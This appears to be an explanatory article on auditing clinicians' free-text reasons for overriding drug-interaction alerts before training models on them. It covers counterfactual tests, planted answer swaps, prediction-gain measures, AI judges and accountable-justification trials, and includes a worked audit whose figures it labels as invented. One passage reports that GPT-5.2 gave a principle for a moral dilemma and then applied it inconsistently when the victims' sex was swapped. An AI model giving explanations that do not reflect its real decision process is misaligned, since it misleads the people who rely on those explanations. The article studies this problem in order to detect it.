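Changed cases can mislead when a reviewer has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose a patient's INR is low and no other antibiotic works, and the doctor would override the alert for either reason alone. Removing one reason doesn't change her decision, so by the strict definition neither is operative, even though she considered both. Auditors should therefore also try removing both together.

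Auditors should also change things the reviewer didn't mention. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An auditor could not have removed the stated principle from this case, but changing the victims' sex showed that GPT-5.2 did not apply it consistently.

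The altered case also has to be believable. Mayne and colleagues warn that changing facts one at a time can produce medically inconsistent patients and can't reveal how facts interact. They instead use pairs of real records that differ in one or two features. A hospital could do the same with old charts, although close matches may be rare for unusual patients.

#### Planted swaps

Auditors can reveal that a reviewer is making up reasons by secretly swapping the reviewer's answer for another and asking them to justify it, because the reviewer never made that choice. Auditors should also ask for justifications on ordinary trials, as Wu did, so that the request doesn't give the swap away. Some people notice a swap and keep quiet, so auditors should count a justification as made up only if it relies on something unique to the swapped-in answer.

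Four swaps per person, the number Wu used, are too few to judge an individual. Someone who notices half of all swaps would miss all four about 6% of the time, so around three out of 50 such people would seem unable to notice swaps.

The test also requires lying to people who are trying to help. Wu's participants consented to the study, received a written explanation afterwards and could withdraw their data, though nobody did. Employees may find it harder to refuse, and may trust the review system less once they learn about the deception. Wu also cites research in which people's later choices shifted towards the option they had been tricked into defending. Developers should therefore keep swapped trials out of the training data, and perhaps later judgments of similar items too. Nobody should try this on live medical orders, where an unnoticed swap could leave a patient with the wrong drug.

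#### Features that predict choices

Software can estimate from thousands of choices which features reviewers favour and compare these with the reasons they give. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this for pairs of chatbot answers. A small neural network turns the difference between two answers into 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

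In one dataset, annotators explained their choices between two answers. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% when it received four inactive features instead. An active feature marks a way in which the two answers differ, but that difference may not have affected the choice. The 60.4% is therefore better evidence that annotators mention real differences than that those differences drove their decisions.

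A feature that does predict choices may not be the reason for them either. In the same dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues think sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A hidden dislike of environmentalism seems less likely, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

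Auditors can also show people the inferred reasons and ask whether they agree. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tried this in *From Weights to Words*. Participants made 20 choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. In one version, software suggested three preferences behind each choice, such as a liking for emotional depth, and participants confirmed or removed each one.

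In the dilemmas, these corrections raised the accuracy of predictions about a person's other choices by 4.5 percentage points. For films, they had no detectable effect (−0.7 points), yet participants clearly preferred descriptions of their film tastes that used their corrections. A person's agreement with a reason may therefore show only that it sounds like them. With a finer scale for the corrections, accuracy rose by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films, so the result also depends on how researchers ask for corrections.

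### Measuring whether the reason helps

A reason is useful for prediction if someone who reads it becomes better at predicting decisions in new cases. The simplest measure is

gain = accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it.

A reason that merely restates the decision inflates the gain, which Hase and colleagues call leakage. They trained a language model to predict answers from the question, the explanation or both. The model predicted the answer correctly from the explanation alone for about 85% of human explanations in one dataset and 97% in another. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious.

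An auditor can reduce the effect of leakage by dividing the explanations into those that reveal the answer and those that don't, calculating the gain in accuracy for each group, and averaging the two gains with equal weight. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations reveal the answer and raise accuracy from 70% to 95%, while the other 20 lower it from 70% to 65%. The unadjusted gain is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 5 = 19 percentage points. The adjusted gain is (25 − 5) / 2 = 10 percentage points.

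The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On one set of general knowledge questions, the predictor could name an AI model's answer 92% of the time when given the model's explanation, compared with 90% for human answers and explanations. After the adjustment, the human explanations had a gain of 14.7 points and the model's had a gain of −1.3. But the adjustment is only partial, because the predictor can still read off the answer in the first group, and that counts as a gain.

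Even this adjustment isn't enough for override reasons. People fill one in only when they have overridden the alert, so any reason, even "x", reveals the decision. The predictor has to be given the original decision from the start and predict a different decision.

Mayne and colleagues designed their measure this way for AI models. The predictor sees a case, the model's answer and a similar second case, and predicts the model's answer to the second case with and without the explanation. They divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

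normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, the normalised gain is 8 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 27%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally (2026)* and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior? (2026)* use similar comparisons, and the latter includes human predictors.

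Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations by other AI models that had given the same answer. These predicted the first model's behaviour less well than its own explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. An audit of human reasons could make the same comparison by asking a colleague to guess why the doctor overrode the alert. If the colleague's guess predicts her next decision as well as her own reason does, her reason adds nothing beyond what an outsider could guess. Nisbett and Wilson used the same standard for self-knowledge.

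A high gain doesn't mean the reason is medically sound. For example, "I always override this alert" may perfectly predict a doctor's next ten decisions. A hospital that wants to improve the alert should also have the predictor forecast an expert panel's verdicts on new cases.

#### Repairing the output

Some critiques are useful because they help someone fix an output, even if they don't predict anything. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores a critique by whether the corrected answer is right. An older benchmark scored critiques only by whether they correctly called an answer right or wrong. When people judged a sample of those critiques, they rated 30.1% as low quality. Critiques that were low quality but had the correct verdict made up 26.0% of the whole sample, so the older scoring would have passed about 86% of the low-quality ones.

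A correct repair doesn't always show that the critique helped, because the model may simply have solved the problem again. Half of the solutions Tang and colleagues supplied were already right, so leaving them all unchanged would have scored 50%. On school-level maths problems, GPT-4o scored 84.6% by critiquing and correcting the supplied solutions, an apparent gain of nearly 35 points. But it scored 94.9% when it solved the problems from scratch. Tang and colleagues tried to discourage fresh solutions through their instructions and a later check, though it's not possible to tell from the scores alone how well that worked.

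Critiques can also make correct answers wrong. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o's corrected answers were right 30.5% of the time, less often than the original answers. Newer models may spoil fewer correct answers, but auditors should still include some outputs that need no correction.

A fair test compares revisions made with and without the critique, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did with planted errors. For a reason such as "dose too high for dialysis", a system could revise its recommendation once with the reason and once without it. A pharmacist could then judge the two versions without knowing which one used the reason.

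### Using an AI model as the auditor

An AI model can read thousands of charts and reasons, but it may rate reasons highly because they are well written. People have a similar weakness. When Hase and colleagues asked online workers to rate explanations, the ratings were most strongly associated with whether the explanation revealed the answer and didn't track how much it helped the predictor. AI judges may well make the same mistake, since some approve nearly every critique.

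The safest design is to ask the AI model narrow questions. It can extract each factual claim from the reason and then, in a separate request that omits the reviewer's wording, check whether the chart supports the claim. The reviewer's writing style is less able to influence the answer to "Is there an INR below 2 in the week before this order?" than the answer to "Is this a good reason?"

The auditors can test for a bias towards fluent text by planting reasons whose truth they know. They could write 100 reasons, half of them true and half false, with a polished and a clumsy version of each. A clumsy version of a true reason might read "INR 1.6 mon, recheck thu", and a polished version of a false one might read "After careful consideration of the patient's stable anticoagulation, I elected to proceed". If the AI model accepts 30% of the polished false reasons and 10% of the clumsy ones, style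 is affecting its verdicts. The auditors should then change the model's instructions and test again with new reasons.

A control with a known wrong answer is also useful. In Movva and colleagues' study, the language model matched a third of explanations to inactive features. Some of those matches may reflect real overlaps between features, but others probably come from a lenient judge, so the 60.4% is less impressive than it would look without this control.

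Two AI auditors can agree and both be wrong, because similar models can make the same mistake. Wu's two AI raters agreed perfectly on whether annotators had objected to a swap, but that was an easy question. People should therefore check a random sample of the AI model's verdicts, including those on reasons it accepted. The auditors can use the error rates from that sample to correct the total, but not the individual verdicts.

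### A complete audit of 200 reasons

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on 10,000 overrides of its alert about warfarin and antibiotics. The figures in this example are invented.

The auditors draw a random sample of 200 overrides, all at least three months old, with no more than three from any one clinician. Two pharmacists judge each override from the chart as it stood at the time, without seeing the clinician's reason, and a physician settles disagreements. They consider 36 of the overrides (18%) inappropriate.

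Software finds 60 reasons that are blank, nonsensical or empty phrases such as "reviewed". A pharmacist checks whether the other 140 are true by comparing them with the charts. A promise to monitor counts as kept if someone ordered an INR test within a week, the deadline the hospital chose beforehand. "Not clinically significant" counts as true if the pharmacists thought the warning was unnecessary for that patient.

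In the **test of influence**, 60 clinicians each judge 12 vignettes, four for each of three stated factors, and give a reason for each decision. Half the clinicians see a version with the factor and half see one without it, so each factor has 120 decisions with it and 120 without. For "will monitor", for instance, the version without the factor has a patient who can't get to a laboratory. The auditors can't test "not clinically significant" because it names no factor they could remove.

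To test whether a clinician's reasons are useful, an AI model reads the clinician's decision on one vignette and predicts their decision on another, first without the reason and then with it. Without the reason, the model is right 79% of the time, barely better than the 78% it would score by guessing "override" every time.

| Reason | Number | True or kept (95% interval) | Change in override rate without the factor | Gain in prediction |
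|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, nonsense or empty | 60 | – | – | – |
| "Will monitor" | 70 | 28 (29% to 52%) | −8 points | 0 |
| "Tolerated before" | 30 | 24 (63% to 90%) | −5 points | +1 point |
| "Not clinically significant" | 20 | 6 (15% to 52%) | Not testable | −1 point |
| Typed INR result | 20 | 17 (64% to 95%) | −45 points | +8 points |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the simple one for small samples. The drops of 5 and 8 points could be due to chance, but the drop of 45 is too large for that. Clinicians as a group therefore take the INR into account, although this doesn't prove that every doctor who typed a result had relied on it.

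The reason "tolerated before" is usually true but seems to have little influence on doctors' decisions. The auditors keep it at a reduced weight because earlier use is still relevant to the patient's risk, and they treat it as a fact about the patient rather than as the doctor's motive.

They also discard eight true reasons because the override was inappropriate, so that the model doesn't learn plausible arguments for bad decisions. Two of these reasons were "will monitor", five were "tolerated before" and one was a typed result. Another typed result came from an outside laboratory, and nobody could check it.

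| Reason | Full weight | Reduced weight | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, nonsense or empty | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| "Will monitor" | 0 | 26 | 44 |
| "Tolerated before" | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| "Not clinically significant" | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| Typed INR result | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 51 | 133 |

The hospital keeps the preference label for all 164 appropriate overrides, even those with a blank or false reason, and drops it for the other 36.

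Nobody will read the remaining 9,800 charts, so the auditors turn their results into rules. For "will monitor", software records whether the INR order exists instead of recording the promise. For "tolerated before", it checks the medication log. "Not clinically significant" counts as only a 30% chance that the warning was unnecessary, because 6 of the 20 were true. An AI model that has passed the test with planted reasons checks typed results against the chart.

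The hospital has to use its judgement to set the reduced weight. It could try a quarter and a half, then compare the resulting models on cases that the pharmacists have judged but the models haven't seen. The sample suggests that between 13% and 24% of the remaining overrides are inappropriate, but the hospital can't tell which ones. In the sample, 8% of overrides had reasons good enough for full weight, so the 10,000 overrides probably include about 800 with such reasons, with a plausible range of 500 to 1,300.

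## How to collect reasons worth learning from

In the invented audit, only 8% of the overrides came with a reason good enough to train on at full weight. Auditing more charts won't raise that share, but a different form or review process might. Researchers have tested some such changes in randomised trials, but mostly to see whether they improved clinicians' decisions rather than their written reasons.

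### Justifications that colleagues can see

An accountable justification is a reason that a clinician types for going against advice and that colleagues can read in the patient's record. The risk of being embarrassed by a weak excuse is meant to make clinicians think again.

In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested three measures to reduce antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help, such as colds. They randomised 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to none, some or all of the measures for 18 months. One measure was a list of alternative treatments, and another was a regular email comparing each clinician with the best performers. Under the third, called accountable justification, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic had to type a reason for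 the record or cancel the order. If the clinician left the box blank, the software added the words "No justification given".

Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2% with accountable justifications. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the justifications probably account for only about seven of the 18 percentage points, which is still a large effect for one text box. With the emails, prescribing fell by about five points more than in the control practices. The list of alternatives had no statistically significant effect.

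An earlier, smaller trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found that none of the three measures significantly affected prescribing for these infections. Prescribing for them fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole trial, which left little room for one group to do better than another.

#### Later trials

*Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) tested requiring clinicians to justify opioid prescriptions. The trial included 22,616 patients at 48 practices who had new back pain, headaches or similar complaints and had not received an opioid in the past year. Requiring a justification lowered the odds of an opioid prescription by an estimated 26%, but the plausible range ran from 54% lower to 18% higher. The trial was less informative than planned because clinicians prescribed opioids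 to only 3% of the patients, while the researchers had expected about 20%.

The trial also left out part of Meeker and colleagues' design. At the health systems' request, the record didn't flag when a clinician had given no justification, so clinicians risked less embarrassment by leaving the box blank.

Kraemer and colleagues report that emails comparing clinicians with their peers lowered the odds by 40%. But the odds in those practices were already 40% lower before the emails began, so the practices may have differed from the start.

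The best recent evidence in favour comes from *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024). In 30 of 60 practices, clinicians saw an alert when they ordered a PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer, for a man of 76 or older. If they went ahead, they had to justify the test or have "No justification given" appear in the chart. Over 18 months, testing fell from 32.0 to 28.5 per 100 men a year in the practices with the alert and rose from 28.2 to 32.4 in the others.

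The alert also described the harms of testing and told clinicians that most of their colleagues rarely ordered the test for men of that age, so the trial can't isolate the effect of asking for a justification. Two comparisons suggest that asking mattered. A third alert in the same trial, about overtreated diabetes, didn't ask for a justification and had a much smaller effect. Persell and colleagues also cite a trial of plainer alerts that also didn't ask for one and found no significant reduction in overuse. Neither comparison is strong evidence, since it is probably harder to get a doctor to stop a patient's diabetes drug than to skip a test.

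A second alert in the trial concerned urine tests for older women without specific symptoms. The researchers counted a test as unnecessary if the chart gave no specific reason for it, so clinicians could improve their figures by ordering fewer tests or by recording more symptoms. Total testing fell only slightly, which suggests that much of the improvement came from recording more symptoms. The alert therefore did little to reduce overtesting, but a developer can learn more from a symptom properly entered in the chart than from a hurried justification.

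The effects don't always last after the prompts stop. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that in the year after Meeker and colleagues' trial ended, inappropriate prescribing rose relative to the control practices. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that the effect on PSA tests also faded after the alerts stopped, though the effect on urine tests lasted.

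#### What the clinicians wrote

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (Brown, Zelch and colleagues, 2022) examines all 560 justifications from three pilot studies in Chicago. The alerts that prompted them concerned opioids, drugs that are risky for older patients, and the same PSA and urine tests that Persell and colleagues later studied.

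The justifications averaged 29 characters, slightly longer than "acute pain, short course". Most named a diagnosis or symptom, gave some context, or mentioned a conversation with the patient. Some were a single word, such as "anxiety" or "discussed", and one was "covering for Dr. X". A few were excellent. One doctor justified a PSA test by noting that the patient had bone pain and had refused investigation of an earlier high result.

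Three physicians rated whether each justification described an appropriate decision. They rated 65% as uncertain and had to discuss 70% before settling on a rating. They saw only the text, not the patient's chart, so the 65% reflects how little the justifications conveyed, not how many decisions were doubtful. "Severe sciatica pain" may be a good reason for an opioid if the patient has already tried everything else.

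In about 36% of encounters, the clinicians left the default "No justification given" in the record. They gave the fewest reasons for the PSA and urine tests, justifying only 21% of alerts, though some of the other alerts may have led to cancelled orders. Yet this type of alert later reduced PSA testing in the larger trial. Asking for a reason can therefore improve decisions even if the answers are useless as training data. For example, a clinician who cancels an order because she can't justify it does what the hospital wanted but leaves no text to learn from.

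### Changing what the form asks for

If the aim is to learn from the answers, other changes look more promising. Few have had a proper test on override reasons.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A short menu written for one alert | Partly tested, in a simulation |
| Ordering the promised test inside the alert | Tested, with disappointing use |
| An edit or a preferred alternative instead of an explanation | Tested on AI-written text, a proposal for overrides |
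| Criteria stated before the verdict | Proposal |
| An honest "no reason" option | In use, but not compared with a form that lacks it |
| Detailed questions about a random sample | Proposal |
| Telling reviewers what their comments changed | Proposal |

#### Short menus for one alert

Wright and colleagues recommend shorter, more relevant lists of reasons, which they expect will make answers more accurate. For a warning about taking warfarin with an antibiotic, the list might include "latest INR is low", "no other suitable antibiotic", "warfarin dose already reduced" and "this warning is wrong for this patient". Software or a pharmacist could check most of these against the chart. Russ and colleagues tested a redesigned menu in a simulation, with encouraging results, but they changed several things at once.

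A hospital can't write a separate menu for every pair of drugs, but it may not need to. Where a few alerts produce a large share of the overrides, as at the Mayo Clinic, a few good menus would cover that share.

Some entries should be removed. For example, "Defer to pharmacist" suggests that somebody else will deal with the problem, but Wright and colleagues point out that the software doesn't necessarily tell the pharmacist. A hospital should either remove that option or make it send the pharmacist a message. It should also randomize the order of the remaining options for each user.

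#### Turning a promise into an order

A doctor who picks "will monitor" as a reason for rejecting the advice could order the INR test in the same window, so that the record shows the test was ordered. Wright and colleagues propose this, but only one of their ten sites had done it, and only for a small number of drug interactions.

The best evidence on whether doctors would use such a feature comes from Samal and colleagues' study of a kidney disease alert that had a blood test already ticked. Doctors accepted the test in 28% of alerts, which moved it to a list of orders awaiting signature. They signed about a third of those tests, so about 9% of alerts led directly to a signed test. They signed none of the suggested referrals to a kidney specialist.

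These figures probably understate what an INR button would achieve. The kidney alert appeared when the doctor opened the chart, often before she had spoken to the patient. A drug interaction alert appears when she is already placing orders. Doctors also acted outside the alert, so a developer who looked only at clicks inside the window would miss most of its effect. Patients whose doctors saw the alert got care in line with its advice 50% of the time, compared with 35% for the others.

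A button won't fix everything, though, since the Boston prescribers could order tests through the software and most of the tests they promised were missing from the charts. A stricter form could accept "will monitor" only with a signed order or a note of where the test will happen. That might produce more tests, or it might lead doctors to choose "benefit outweighs risk" instead, so a hospital should watch for a shift to other reasons. It should also avoid ticking orders in advance, because doctors sometimes sign those by mistake.

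#### An edit instead of an explanation

Suppose a system recommends 10 mg of a drug and the doctor changes it to 5 mg. The edit shows that she objected to the dose, not the drug, without her having to describe her thinking. An edit is also harder to fake than a stated reason, because the patient will take the 5 mg. The software can often collect these edits without asking the doctor, by linking the rejected recommendation to whatever she orders next.

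NVIDIA has collected many edits of AI answers, but its editors seemed reluctant to rewrite much. A small edit may therefore mean that the answer was nearly right or that the reviewer was tired.

An edit also doesn't show when the same change would be right again. The doctor may have halved the dose because the patient's kidneys are weak, or because she halves every first dose. One extra step, such as asking her to click on the chart entry that made the difference, could help tell these reasons apart. She might still click on something she noticed afterwards, but her answer would at least be a specific fact that a learner could use in other cases.

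Asking reviewers to suggest an alternative is different from offering them one. In the opioid trial, Kraemer and colleagues linked the alert to a ready-made set of other treatments, but clinicians opened the set in only 13 of 447 cases.

#### Criteria before the verdict

Reviewers could also state their criteria before they see the recommendation. A group of doctors might agree to combine warfarin with the antibiotic only if the latest INR was below 3 and a test was booked within a week. Because they set the rule beforehand, they could not have invented it to excuse a particular override, and software could check each case against it.

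People don't always follow the rules they state, as the study of British GPs and cholesterol drugs found. These mismatches would be useful. If a doctor overrides the alert for a patient with an INR of 3.6, either the doctor made a mistake or the rule is missing something, and somebody can ask about that patient while the doctor still remembers. But having to name criteria could change the judgment, as it did for the students tasting jam.

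#### An honest "no reason"

If a form requires a reason, reviewers who don't have one will enter one anyway. The option "I'd rather not give a reason" would let them continue without adding a made-up one to the data. The accountable justification alerts similarly let clinicians leave the reason blank, and they often did.

The phrase "No justification given" is a mild reprimand. That is sensible if the aim is to discourage overrides, but some people may type "pain" just to avoid it. A neutral phrase would be better for learning. A hospital could randomise the two wordings and check whether the neutral one produces fewer false reasons or just fewer reasons of every kind.

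#### More detail, less often

When every comment is optional, reviewers write very few. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, studied alerts in New York that advised less aggressive diabetes treatment for older patients. Clinicians could add a comment, and did so for 764 of 66,634 alerts (1.2%). Most of the comments were negative. In 308, clinicians disagreed with the guideline itself, and in 203 they complained about workflow, for example that the alert had reached the wrong person. The trial of these alerts had found no effect on prescribing, and the comments help to explain why.

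But the people who comment aren't typical. Viswanadham and colleagues found that women commented less often than men, and that clinicians commented less often when the patient was a woman or socially vulnerable.

A random sample avoids this. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 overrides a year, of which 1,000 come from rare types of alert and 9,000 from common ones. It asks clinicians to explain in detail a random 200 from each group. If each explanation takes two minutes, this takes about 13 hours of clinicians' time, compared with 56 hours for a 20-second form on every override.

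Because the hospital chose the sample, it can correct for the uneven rates. Each answer about a rare alert stands for five overrides, and each answer about a common one stands for 45. If 60 of the rare group and 20 of the common group say that the alert was wrong, the estimate for the whole year is

60 × 5 + 20 × 45 = 1,200 overrides, or 12%.

Pooling the 400 answers would give 20%. The correction works only if nearly everyone in the sample replies, so the hospital should set aside time for them to answer soon after the decision.

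#### Telling reviewers what changed

Clinicians may write "x" because they assume nobody reads the comments. A hospital could write back: "You told us the patient was already taking carvedilol. We added the drug to the list, and these alerts have nearly stopped." Such replies take little work and seem likely to encourage specific comments, but none of the override studies described here measured their effect. A simple trial would be to send them to half of the people who comment and count how many checkable comments each half writes afterwards. The hospital should also count false complaints, since some people may learn to complain just to get rid of an alert.

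### Reasons for court and reasons for learning

A clinician who expects a lawyer to read her reason for overriding an alert has little incentive to write "I didn't read the alert" or "I've never prescribed this drug". In *Enhancing Standardized and Structured Recording by Elderly Care Physicians*, Dutch doctors often told interviewers that they keep records to justify themselves if something goes wrong. "You do write down a lot just in case," one said. They gave lower priority to keeping records for research and quality improvement.

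Accountable justifications make this conflict worse because they work by making people care how their reasons look. The obvious answer is to use two channels. The chart would hold what colleagues need for the patient's care, such as "INR 1.6, retest Thursday". The other channel would go to the people who maintain the system, like the feedback faces at Vanderbilt and in Boston, and could include comments such as "this alert is useless" or "I wasn't sure how to start the drug". None of these studies compared what the same clinicians write in each place, so it is only a guess that they would be more honest in a separate channel.

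A separate channel isn't automatically confidential. US law protects some safety reports that hospitals prepare for outside patient safety organisations, but it doesn't protect the medical record, and hospitals may have to hand over other feedback in a lawsuit. They should get legal advice before they promise confidentiality. Managers also shouldn't use the comments to rate individual doctors. Brown and colleagues suggest that justifications could become a measure of clinicians' performance. That might be fair to patients, but it would give doctors another reason to write what looks good.

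#### Private data and passwords

Typed reasons also raise a privacy problem. Wright and colleagues chose not to collect free text from their ten sites because they had found in earlier work that it often contained protected health information and sometimes passwords. They don't explain how the passwords got there, but a busy person can easily type one into the wrong box when a window pops up. Several sites would share only anonymous totals.

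Passwords and patient details in comments are a greater risk if the comments are used to train a language model, which can memorise rare strings and repeat them later. A hospital should scan comments before they leave its own systems, delete anything that looks like a password, and have the user change it. Removing names isn't enough, because "the mayor's wife, allergic to penicillin" still identifies the patient.

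Redaction can also remove information that a learner needs. One of the two standard US methods for anonymizing health records requires deleting exact dates, so "INR booked 14 March" would become "INR booked". Replacing the date with "in three days" preserves the timing. Better still, software inside the hospital could turn the comment into a checked fact, such as "INR test ordered within a week: yes", and export only that.

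### What US rules require

The federal certification rules that took effect for record software in 2025 partly supported this kind of learning. The software had to let users give feedback on decision support and let the hospital export it in a computer-readable format. However, comments were optional, and the requirement covered alerts based on explicit clinical rules but not predictive models, whose developers probably have the most use for such feedback.

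The rules have since loosened. In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove or revise most of its certification criteria, and the HTI-5 Final Rule followed. Because certification may not supply the data, a hospital that wants to learn from overrides would do better with a software contract that lets it export the recommendation as the clinician saw it, what the clinician did instead, any reason given, and whether the promised test took place.
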